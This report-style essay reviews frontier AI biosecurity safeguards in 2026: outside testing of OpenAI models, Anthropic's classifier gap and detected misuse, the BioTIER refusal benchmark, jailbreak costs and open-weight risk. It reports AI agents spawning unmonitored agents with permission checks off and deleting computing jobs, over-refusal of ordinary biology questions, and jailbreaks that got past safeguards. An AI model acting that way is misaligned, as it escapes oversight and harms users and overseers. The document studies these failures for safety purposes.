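SecureBio found a similar trade-off in its outside test. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra, and GPT-6 Luna, a faster one. It rated both High for cybersecurity and gave them the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November and rated both Critical, the top level, for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, a level GPT-6 Astra had not reached.

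SecureBio, an outside tester, found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology safeguards before release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) covers several versions of the model, including one with the biology classifiers off. That version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders, whereas GPT-6 Astra had often refused them in the same conditions. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after getting access, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

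Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would not have noticed that one layer had stopped contributing on this task. The classifiers were providing nearly all the protection. SecureBio could see this only because OpenAI let it test the layers separately. The episode is good evidence for outside testing and shows the risk of relying only on results for the complete system.

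### A standard without a number

Critics objected to the wording long before Astra. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the High standard "super vague" and said it was unclear what level of assurance would be enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had promised "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The framework lists better kinds of evidence but, like the AI Security Institute's five steps, doesn't specify how good the results must be.

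The older policy had a clearer limit. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Replacing that limit with a judgment about safeguards gave more freedom to OpenAI, which earns money from releases. Its advisory group can't block a launch, and outsiders test the safeguards only when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and good testers are available.

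OpenAI has real reasons to avoid a single pass mark. Test scores can mislead. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI believes the model's training data may have included some of the flaws in the test. In one case Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different one from memory. A company with a fixed target might also train its model to pass the test without making it much safer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, adds that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see".

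These are good arguments against treating a threshold as binding, but not against publishing one. For dangerous abilities, OpenAI already publishes indicative thresholds, reports each score beside them, and lets the advisory group overrule the result if a test turns out to be flawed. Its framework calls for similar thresholds for safeguards, but the Astra card doesn't give any, so a reader can't tell whether refusing 91.5% of jailbreak prompts was better or worse than OpenAI required.

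Outside testing only partly answers the criticism that OpenAI judges itself. SecureBio's findings led to a repair, and the four red-teaming companies had more information than an ordinary attacker would. But none of them decided whether the safeguards were sufficient, and the public saw the four companies' results only in OpenAI's summary. If OpenAI set thresholds for the safeguards before testing and let the testers publish their results, outsiders could check its judgment much better, even if it kept the final say.

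## Anthropic's monitoring in practice, an eleven-month gap and detected misuse

Red-teaming and test scores show how safeguards perform when they are switched on, but not whether a developer keeps them on for everyone or whether anyone notices when a dangerous request gets through. Two reports that Anthropic published in 2026 give rare evidence on both points. In its second Risk Report, on 14 August, the company disclosed that its biology classifiers had not been running for about 50,000 people for eleven months. In a threat report on 10 September, it described people it had caught misusing its models, including scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons.

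### One setting, two failures

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use those judgments in training. Anthropic gets many of these workers from outside vendors, and the workers use separate human-feedback platforms. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers did not run on any traffic from these platforms between May 2025, when the company first deployed the classifiers, and April 2026. The workers had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time, an average of some 2,700 each. The vast majority of the workers could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

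The cause was a setting intended only for Anthropic's internal use. It turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, two layers that were supposed to back each other up. If it had turned off only blocking, reviewers would still have seen flagged conversations accumulate and could have asked where they came from. Instead, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

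The absence of flags should have been a warning. The newer classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe flag about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,000 flags, or 200 a day. Contractors' conversations differ from customers', so the true number could be very different, but it is very unlikely to have been zero. An automatic alert for any large source of traffic that produces no flags would probably have exposed the fault within days.

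Anthropic left the vetting of these contractors to the vendors. It now says that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. It adds in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer. The contractors had the same exemption as vetted scientists, but without the manual check or the monitoring.

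SB 53 probably did not oblige Anthropic to report any of this, and thezvi gives the company credit for volunteering it.

### What the search of old conversations found

Anthropic could investigate because it had kept the transcripts. It prompted one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to look for harmful biological content in every message that people had sent through the platforms during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and 62 came from neither.

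Staff read all 62, along with a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

This is good evidence that misuse was not widespread. If 20 of the workers had been trying to build weapons, and the search had only an even chance of noticing each one, the chance of missing all 20 would be about one in a million. If only one careful person had been trying, the chance of missing them would be one in two.

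The narrowing from 1,197 to 62 also assumes that people in the two larger groups were doing their jobs. That assumption is weakest for the red-teamers, because Anthropic names red-teaming as the job an attacker could have taken. Finding nothing in 30 of 378 transcripts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 34 bad ones in the whole group. Reading all 378 might not have settled the matter either, because a genuine red-teamer and an attacker with the same job ask the same questions and differ in what they do with the answers.

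Misuse spread over a long period is even harder to find. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that someone can divide a large project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. A search that scores one transcript at a time can't detect such a project unless someone then links everything the same person asked over several months.

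Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document on ai.rud.is, gives the reasoning, which is that serious help with a weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. But a short conversation limits an attacker only if the attacker can't start another. The average worker had about eight exchanges a day, and Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can use at most three answers a day. Most of those exchanges were presumably assigned work unrelated to biology, so Anthropic's conclusion is still reasonable, but the search and the small number of people who want such weapons support it more than the length of the conversations does.

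Anthropic could not repeat this search for every kind of user, because it keeps business customers' traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. If the same fault had affected those customers for eleven months, investigators could have examined only the last 30 days of traffic.

### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, when the gap was nine months old. The report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low, and its argument depended on the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August it raised its assessment of the risk in February to "low".

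The new rating corrects an argument that had assumed the safeguards covered everyone who could reach the models. It doesn't record any harm, since the search had found no clear misuse. Anthropic also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about, and is struck by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect. He adds that if someone claimed to have beaten Anthropic's classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak. Bug bounties pay people to look for ways through a classifier. They are much less likely to reveal a group of users who never meet it.

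The August report describes other failures of the same type. In one, according to ai.rud.is, old instructions led some of Anthropic's internal AI agents to start further agents with permission checks off and no monitoring. Staff found out when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. In another, according to thezvi, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models. Neither failure involved weapons or a malicious user, but the report describes three controls that people at one company wrongly believed were working, which makes a fourth quite plausible.

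Anthropic attaches no probabilities to "very low" and "low", so it is hard to know how large the step from one to the other is. It did give some figures for novel weapons, where it still rated the risk low with substantial uncertainty. It put the chance that a given threat actor would try to develop a weapon much worse than COVID-19 at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then release the weapon, on purpose or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. The overall estimates it cites run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range.

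thezvi objects that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps, which is the very thing a risk report is supposed to assess. He also considers the figures for release far too low, particularly for accidents. Whoever is right, nobody could use a range that wide to calculate how much danger a missing classifier adds. A company can honestly move its rating up by one word without knowing whether the risk has doubled or grown tenfold.

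Outside reviewers have not tested the corrected biology rating. Anthropic made the original judgment, found the error and decided how much it mattered. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, covers a different part of Anthropic's risk report. The reviewers worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

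### The people a specification forgets

Anthropic considered seven routes to dangerous help in its 2025 case for the ASL-3 safeguards, but getting hired by a vendor was not one of them. The standards were written with customers and thieves in mind. A contractor whose job includes talking to the model is neither, so no requirement clearly applied.

A specification that lists products will always be open to this mistake, because companies create new ways to reach a model for their own convenience and don't think of them as products. A safer specification would cover people instead, requiring that nobody who can get an answer from the model, whether customer, contractor or employee, can get dangerous help unless they are on a list of exemptions. Each entry on the list would have to name the checks that replace the classifiers. A developer could test its coverage with little effort by sending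 every route a few requests each day that the classifiers should flag, and raising an alarm if any route produced no flag.

Contractors were also behind a separate incident. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few people at data-labelling vendors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public, without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody obtained weights or customer data, and Anthropic judged the risk to be low after reviewing the logs.

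The 90 minutes show that Anthropic can respond quickly, but the route had been open for several weeks by then, and the warning came from outside the company. Safety cases like the one by Clymer and colleagues rely on a time limit for repairs that starts when the developer identifies a problem. In both contractor incidents, the problem went unidentified for much longer than any repair took.

Anthropic also considered whether an outsider could get around the classifiers by hijacking an exempt user's AI agent and giving it weapons work. It judged this route extremely unlikely to provide serious help. One of its arguments was that if hijacking exempt agents were practical, criminals would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing, and nobody has seen them do so. This is sensible but indirect evidence. Criminals already take other people's AI access by simpler means. In one case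 in the September threat report, attackers used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack further organisations.

### The misuse that Anthropic caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that, in the biological cases, the company blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic's systems stopped one such request, the chikungunya grant application that Ortutay reported. According to Zimmermann's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (2026), Anthropic said that no company had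 previously published evidence of this kind.

The phrase "could support" rightly describes the research and leaves the researcher's purpose open. A scientist who applies for a grant to make a virus more transmissible may be reckless, or may sincerely believe that the work will help with vaccines. The cases show that people with real expertise ask Claude for help that could contribute to a weapon, but not that any of them wanted one.

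These cases also don't fit well with the threat model behind the ASL-3 safeguards, which centres on someone without expertise who needs weeks of guidance. The people involved were scientists, and an expert may need only one difficult question answered. A few examples can't show that experts are the greater danger, and experts may be easier to notice because they write in technical language.

All the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another on its answers, Anthropic found none on Fable or Mythos. It is tempting to credit the stronger safeguards, but there are other explanations:

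- Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of the nine months, and Mythos only ever to selected users.
- Because flagged requests to Fable can fall back to an Opus model, misuse that begins on Fable could end up on Opus.
- Anthropic can only count the misuse it finds.

The two documents also overlap in time. From December 2025 until April 2026, the system did not record biology flags from the human-feedback platforms, so none could have reached an investigator.

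### How misuse got through

The threat report shows more about how safeguards fail in its sections on other subjects, where Anthropic describes events in detail. Most of these cases are not catastrophic by any definition, but the attackers faced some of the same layers of safeguards. In one case, Claude refused a request for a report to help Chinese security officials suppress unrest, but when the user asked in a different way, it provided guidance that named ten private citizens to target. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly".

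Similarly, Claude refused two groups linked to Iranian security agencies when they asked openly for profiles of people or for propaganda, but it often helped them write surveillance software. Safeguards against biological misuse have the same weakness, because a request for one technical component looks like ordinary work and is harder to refuse than a request that states its purpose.

In each case Anthropic says it stopped the activity, used what it learned to improve its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies. Stopping the activity sometimes achieved little. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the system runs on the agency's own computers with other models, so the ban did not affect it. Someone who had already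 obtained a plan for growing a virus would likewise still have it after a ban.

It therefore matters which layer caught a case. In a threat report, misuse that the developer disrupted can include both a request that a classifier blocked at once and an account that investigators found after it had received useful answers for months.

Anthropic says it caught several attacks made through hijacked customer accounts only by examining many requests over time, and gives this as a reason for keeping traffic for 30 days. The argument is convincing, but customers who chose Anthropic because it stored nothing lose that protection.

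### What nobody has counted

The number of detected cases doesn't show how much misuse there is, because nobody knows how many cases went undetected. If a company catches five people seeking help with weapons, there may have been five in all or five hundred. A rise from five to ten next year could mean that more people are trying, or that the investigators have improved. Anthropic also states that it chose its examples because they were notable and new, so the proportions among them, say between fraud and biology, can't be used to estimate how common each kind of misuse is in general.

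Developers could estimate the share of attackers they miss by having testers pose as attackers on ordinary accounts, without telling the monitoring team, and counting how many the team finds. If it catches 12 of 20, it probably misses about 40% of attackers who behave as the testers did. Real attackers may be more careful, so the true share could be higher.

Another method estimates how many abusive accounts were missed by comparing two searches of the same traffic. Suppose the first search finds 20 abusive accounts, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second search found half of the accounts that the first one did, which suggests that it finds about half of all abusive accounts. Its 15 accounts would then imply a total of about 30. The two searches together found 25, so both would have missed about five.

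That calculation assumes the two methods make independent mistakes. If both overlook people who split their work into innocent-looking pieces, the real number of missed accounts will be higher. It also covers only traffic that the developer searches. Before April 2026, either method would have missed everyone on the human-feedback platforms if it relied on the classifiers' records.

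## BioTIER and outside tests of safeguards across companies

Developers mostly test their safeguards with their own questions, so nobody can meaningfully compare a refusal rate from OpenAI with one from Anthropic. A fair comparison requires an outsider to put the same questions to every company's models. In July 2026 SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-6.2 Astra, published such a comparison for biology. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 542 questions and how 52 models from ten developers responded to them.

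### Three tiers as a written specification

BioTIER sorts its questions, or prompts, into three tiers according to who should get an answer.

| Tier | Prompts | Examples of subjects | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens; evading checks on DNA orders | Nobody, apart from specially vetted evaluators |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | General methods of engineering viruses | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
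| Related Biology | 144 | Immunology, genetics, the history of weapons programmes | Everyone |

Together the tiers specify what a model should block and for whom. The two restricted tiers cover 29 themes, each with a short description that a developer could use to train a classifier. The open tier helps show what a model shouldn't block, because 10 of its 24 themes cover risky subjects at a harmless level of detail. SecureBio also rates the likely skill of the person writing each prompt as low, medium or high. But unlike the kind of safeguard requirement the AI Security Institute recommends, BioTIER doesn't state how skilled or well-funded an attacker the safeguards must withstand, and it has no pass mark.

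Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts, and each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of review. SecureBio developed the tiers with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. No government was a partner, although 174 of the 398 restricted prompts concern pathogens or toxins on official control lists. Several AI companies helped fund the work but had no say in the tiers or the analysis. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that experts must judge subjectively where the boundaries lie.

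The middle tier is the easiest to dispute because a public model gets credit for refusing a virologist's routine work question. This assumes that the virologist can ask it through a verified account, but if the company has no trusted-access programme, the virologist gets no answer.

### Why the benchmark needs two scores

The refuse score is the share of the 398 restricted prompts that a model declines to answer. The permit score is the share of the 144 open prompts that the model answers.

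Neither the refuse score nor the permit score is enough to judge a model on its own. A model that refuses everything gets a refuse score of 100% and a permit score of 0%, and a model that refuses nothing gets the reverse, so each would look perfect on one of the scores. Merging the results into a single percentage would not help, since the first model would get 73% and the second 27% simply because SecureBio wrote more restricted prompts than open ones.

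A model that refused half of all questions at random would get 50% on both scores. If a model's refusals don't depend on what a question is about, the two scores should add up to about 100, so a higher total shows that the model distinguishes dangerous questions from harmless ones.

SecureBio put each prompt to each model ten times, as a single question without tools or a follow-up. A request blocked by the developer's classifier counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. A detailed reply counted as an answer even if it included a warning, while a vague reply counted as a refusal. The three graders agreed about 96% of the time.

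### Results by developer

The table gives each developer's refuse scores when SecureBio first tested its models, between April and June 2026.

| Developer | Highest refuse score | Lowest refuse score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 28.1% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| xAI | 80.2% (Grok 4.20) | 77.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning) |
| OpenAI | 76.1% (o3-pro) | About 11% (GPT-4 series) |
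| Google DeepMind | 54.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) | About 9% (Gemini 2.5 series) |
| Alibaba | 30–50% (Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.7 Max) | Below 30% (Qwen3-235B) |
| Z.ai | 33.4% (GLM 5.2) | Only one model tested |
| Meta and Moonshot | Below 30% | Below 30% |
| DeepSeek | Below 30% (V4 Pro) | 5.6% (V3.1) |
| Mistral | 10.2% | 9.1% |

Differences within a company can be as large as those between companies. Eight Claude models scored above 90%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 41.1%, because Anthropic puts its ASL-3 safeguards on its more capable models. That is defensible if the smaller models can't help much with a weapon, but it means that only some of Anthropic's models refuse dangerous biology questions.

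Most models had permit scores above 98%. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most cautious models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowest at 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 next at 78.7%. Marshall and colleagues attribute this mainly to overly strict judgments near the boundary, but their breakdown only partly supports that. Of the 33 open prompts that Sonnet 4.6 usually refused, 23 were close to the boundary. The other 10 were about ordinary biology, including three of the six questions on protein engineering. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused about 12% of the questions unconnected to a risky subject.

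A model can have a high refuse score without leaving so many open prompts unanswered. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 94.9%, almost as high as Sonnet 4.6, and still answered at least 86% of the open prompts.

Nearly all the models scored poorly on one theme in the most restricted tier. SecureBio keeps the theme's name secret. Of the 52 models, 36 answered all 12 prompts on this theme, and even Sonnet 4.6 answered half. Marshall and colleagues call this a blind spot, but it could also mean that developers disagree with SecureBio about whether the subject is dangerous. A refusal benchmark measures agreement with the people who wrote it, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

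The least cautious model limits how much other models' refusals can achieve. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts by itself, and adding the other 51 models raised the total only to 388. Someone Claude refuses can ask another company's model instead, though a weaker model's answer may well be wrong. Four leading closed models that SecureBio retested in July together answered only about 60% of the restricted prompts, and Opus 4.8 answered none that the other three had all refused.

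### Scores that change after release

SecureBio retested those four models with the same prompts and grading on 2 July, five to seven weeks after their first tests. Three had changed substantially. SecureBio began regularly testing a range of models in October, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two more large changes.

| Model | Period | Refuse score | Permit score |
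|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% → 73.5% | Within about 2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% → 52.3% | Within about 2 points |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% → 68.0% | Within about 2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% → 95.0% | Within about 2 points |
| Grok 4.7 | October to November | 88.5% → about 80% | Slight rise, at 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | Near 99% throughout | 37.3% → 56.7% |

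The safeguards evidently changed even though the models kept the same names. In May, every refusal SecureBio recorded for Gemini 3.1 Pro came from the model itself. By July, almost all of its refusals were blocks imposed before the user saw an answer, so Google had probably added or tightened a filter. The autumn changes to Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 also came from a shift in how often such blocks occurred.

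Within a week, the number of open prompts Opus 5.5 answered rose from about 54 of 144 to about 82, while it did almost as well as before on the restricted ones. This fits Anthropic's statement that it had kept reducing its classifiers' false alarms. But the new score is still about 20 points below that of Sonnet 4.6, the lowest-scoring of the 52 models in the original paper. Most of this difference is probably due to Opus 5.5's broad biology safeguards, which are like those on Fable 5.1. If Anthropic's apps pass blocked questions to another model, as they did for Fable 5, app users may get more answers than the score implies.

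A score at launch therefore describes the safeguards on the day of the test. A developer can retrain a classifier within hours, or adjust how readily it blocks requests, without changing the model or announcing anything. In its plan for a working group on biological evaluations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) says that a result is specific to one configuration of a system, including its safeguards, and to one testing procedure. Someone who relied on GPT-5.5's May score in July would have overestimated its refusals by 15 points.

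A company might deliberately loosen its safeguards because scientists complain, so a falling score isn't always a mistake. GPT-5.5's permit score was already too close to 100% to show any benefit from such a change. But its extra answers were spread across both restricted tiers, so helping legitimate researchers is unlikely to be the only reason its score fell.

GovAI has recommended that developers report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with the rate of false alarms. BioTIER makes such reporting possible, and the repeated tests also record what happens after a system card is published, which the card itself can't cover.

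### What a refusal test leaves out

SecureBio asks its questions directly and in English, without jailbreaks or long conversations in which a user approaches a forbidden subject gradually. Like other fixed test sets, BioTIER can't show what happens when someone rewords a refused question.

Testing one question at a time also misses everything a developer does after the model answers. If two companies' models answer the same dangerous question, both get the same score on it, even if one company bans the account that evening and the other never looks at its logs.

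The benchmark doesn't measure whether an answer would help anyone. Wrong advice counts the same as advice that works, so a weak model with few safeguards scores worse than a strong one that answers slightly less often. Marshall and colleagues describe the refuse score as a measure of a model's refusal policy, which limits how much information a user could get, and not as a measure of uplift.

Developers might also train their models on the test prompts, which they can obtain for evaluation. A model that has learned to refuse those 398 questions might still answer others like them, so SecureBio kept some prompts back to check for this. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists planned extensions, including jailbreaks, other languages, the quality of answers, and chemical, radiological and nuclear subjects.

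### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

Companies rank quite differently when testers try to break through their safeguards. In the spring, xAI's best refuse score on BioTIER was the second highest, after Anthropic's. But when FAR.AI attacked four leading models, xAI's Grok 4.5 was the easiest to break. The two tests used different versions of Grok, so the results are only loosely comparable, but refusing a plain question is clearly much easier than withstanding an attack.

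FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. A jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested cost $58 to find, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

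These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, adding expertise produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. If the test finds no jailbreak in a model, that is also only weak evidence that none exists. Five days after FAR.AI published its results, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, mentioned in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

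The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how much expert time it takes to get past an AI system's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they attacked, and these gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But some jailbreaks had become much harder to find. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading system, and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to get them from another released six months later.

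That is real progress, but the 40-fold figure comes from comparing only two systems, in the subject that companies defend best. AISI found that some equally recent systems still gave way to simple, widely available jailbreaks. Protection also varied by subject within the same model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of AISI's staff, reported that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Protection varies partly because companies build extra classifiers for particular subjects and rely on the model's refusal training for the rest. Subjects with few legitimate uses are also easier to block without harming honest users.

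The Institute analyzed data from a public attack competition and found that more capable models were not reliably safer, since differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them. This makes it easier for a company that is behind to catch up, because it doesn't need a better model first.

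By late November 2026 the AI Security Institute had not published a second edition. Its later tests of single models, such as Fable 5, used different tasks, so their results can't be used to extend the 40-fold comparison. Hours of expert work may also be becoming a less useful measure. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated method of finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, and an attacker with such a tool would rely on computing power instead of hours of work.

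### What outside testers may see and publish

Anyone with an ordinary account could run a test like BioTIER, which is why SecureBio can publish scores that name the companies. Tests that examine each layer separately need the developer's cooperation. The Institute has that cooperation, but its Trends Report doesn't name the companies whose safeguards it compares, even where it reports that one system took 40 times as long to break as another. Before that report, the Institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

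SecureBio promises to disclose which evaluations it ran, the settings, the results and how much access it had, but it necessarily withholds hazardous material. It gives the full set of BioTIER prompts only to developers and verified researchers, so most outsiders can't check whether SecureBio put a prompt in the right tier.

Individual researchers face tighter limits. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from discussing flaws without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Both companies grade the severity of each report using criteria that participants can't see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI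 evidence that a universal jailbreak produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

A company needs time to fix a jailbreak before it becomes public, so a temporary ban on disclosure is reasonable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to permanent bans. They want researchers to be free to describe their findings in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed, and to inform governments at any time. They also propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports and pass them to every affected company, as a similar body has done for ordinary software flaws since 1988.

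Anthropic already has a process closer to this for cyberattacks. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an agreement, publish it after settling the timing with Anthropic, and warn other companies whose models have the same flaw. For biological weapons, where a leak or a delay could do far more harm, a researcher in Anthropic's bounty programme has no clear right to warn other companies.

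## gpt-oss and models whose weights are public

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone in June 2026, and bring it back with a new classifier, because its customers never had a copy of the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that power. OpenAI, for example, cannot recall downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month.

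### What disappears with the download

| Safeguard | Model on the developer's computers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks and trusted access | The developer decides who gets in | Anyone can run the model |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Screen the traffic | The user can leave them out |
| Refusal training | Backed up by classifiers | Comes with the weights, but users can train it away |
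| Review of conversations | Can reveal patterns of abuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Bans | Cut off an abusive user | There is no account to close |
| Repair and withdrawal | Reach every user at once | Reach only people who choose to update |
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Lasts | Lasts, unless someone teaches the model what it missed |

Some developers publish classifiers alongside their models. These help honest companies that build products on the model, but an attacker simply doesn't run them.

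Training away a model's refusals takes some skill, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one professional team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for ordinary users. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Casper and colleagues say that thousands of such modified text models already exist. A hosted model's safeguards would delay the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case for weeks, but with one of these modified models the novice would lose almost no time. The largest open models need expensive hardware, which keeps some people from running them privately.

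### How OpenAI judged gpt-oss

Because users could remove the safeguards on gpt-oss, OpenAI had to justify releasing it by arguing that the model was unable to give catastrophic help even without them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach High, the level at which OpenAI's policy requires strong safeguards before release. It also examines whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in dangerous areas of biology.

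To find out, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise, specialist data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI used its own training methods to make one copy as capable as possible in biology and another in cyberattacks. It also trained the model to stop refusing, which cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero. OpenAI kept the retrained copies private.

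| Retrained copy | Against o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High | Against the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the rest | Generally the most capable, often narrowly; clearly ahead on one test of fixing laboratory mistakes |
| Cyberattack | 3 points behind on professional-level challenges; like o3, it completed none of five simulated network attacks unaided | Not compared |

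OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

The answer to the second question depended partly on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained copy generally did better. During the work, two other Chinese developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. Their scores were close enough for OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier of open models. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but none of these rivals, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which makes the conclusion more cautious.

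METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before release. They saw a draft and unpublished details, and had an hour to question the people who had done the work. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as very urgent, and so added training data and a new biology test. It rejected a proposal to give the model better supporting software in every test because it expected little benefit. OpenAI alone decided whether the results justified releasing the model.

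The study's main weakness is that it only shows what OpenAI could get out of the model in 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and anyone who has the weights can try again every year with better methods. A developer can plan to reassess and repair the safeguards on a hosted model, but if OpenAI reassesses gpt-oss and finds a problem, it can do little about the copies people have already downloaded.

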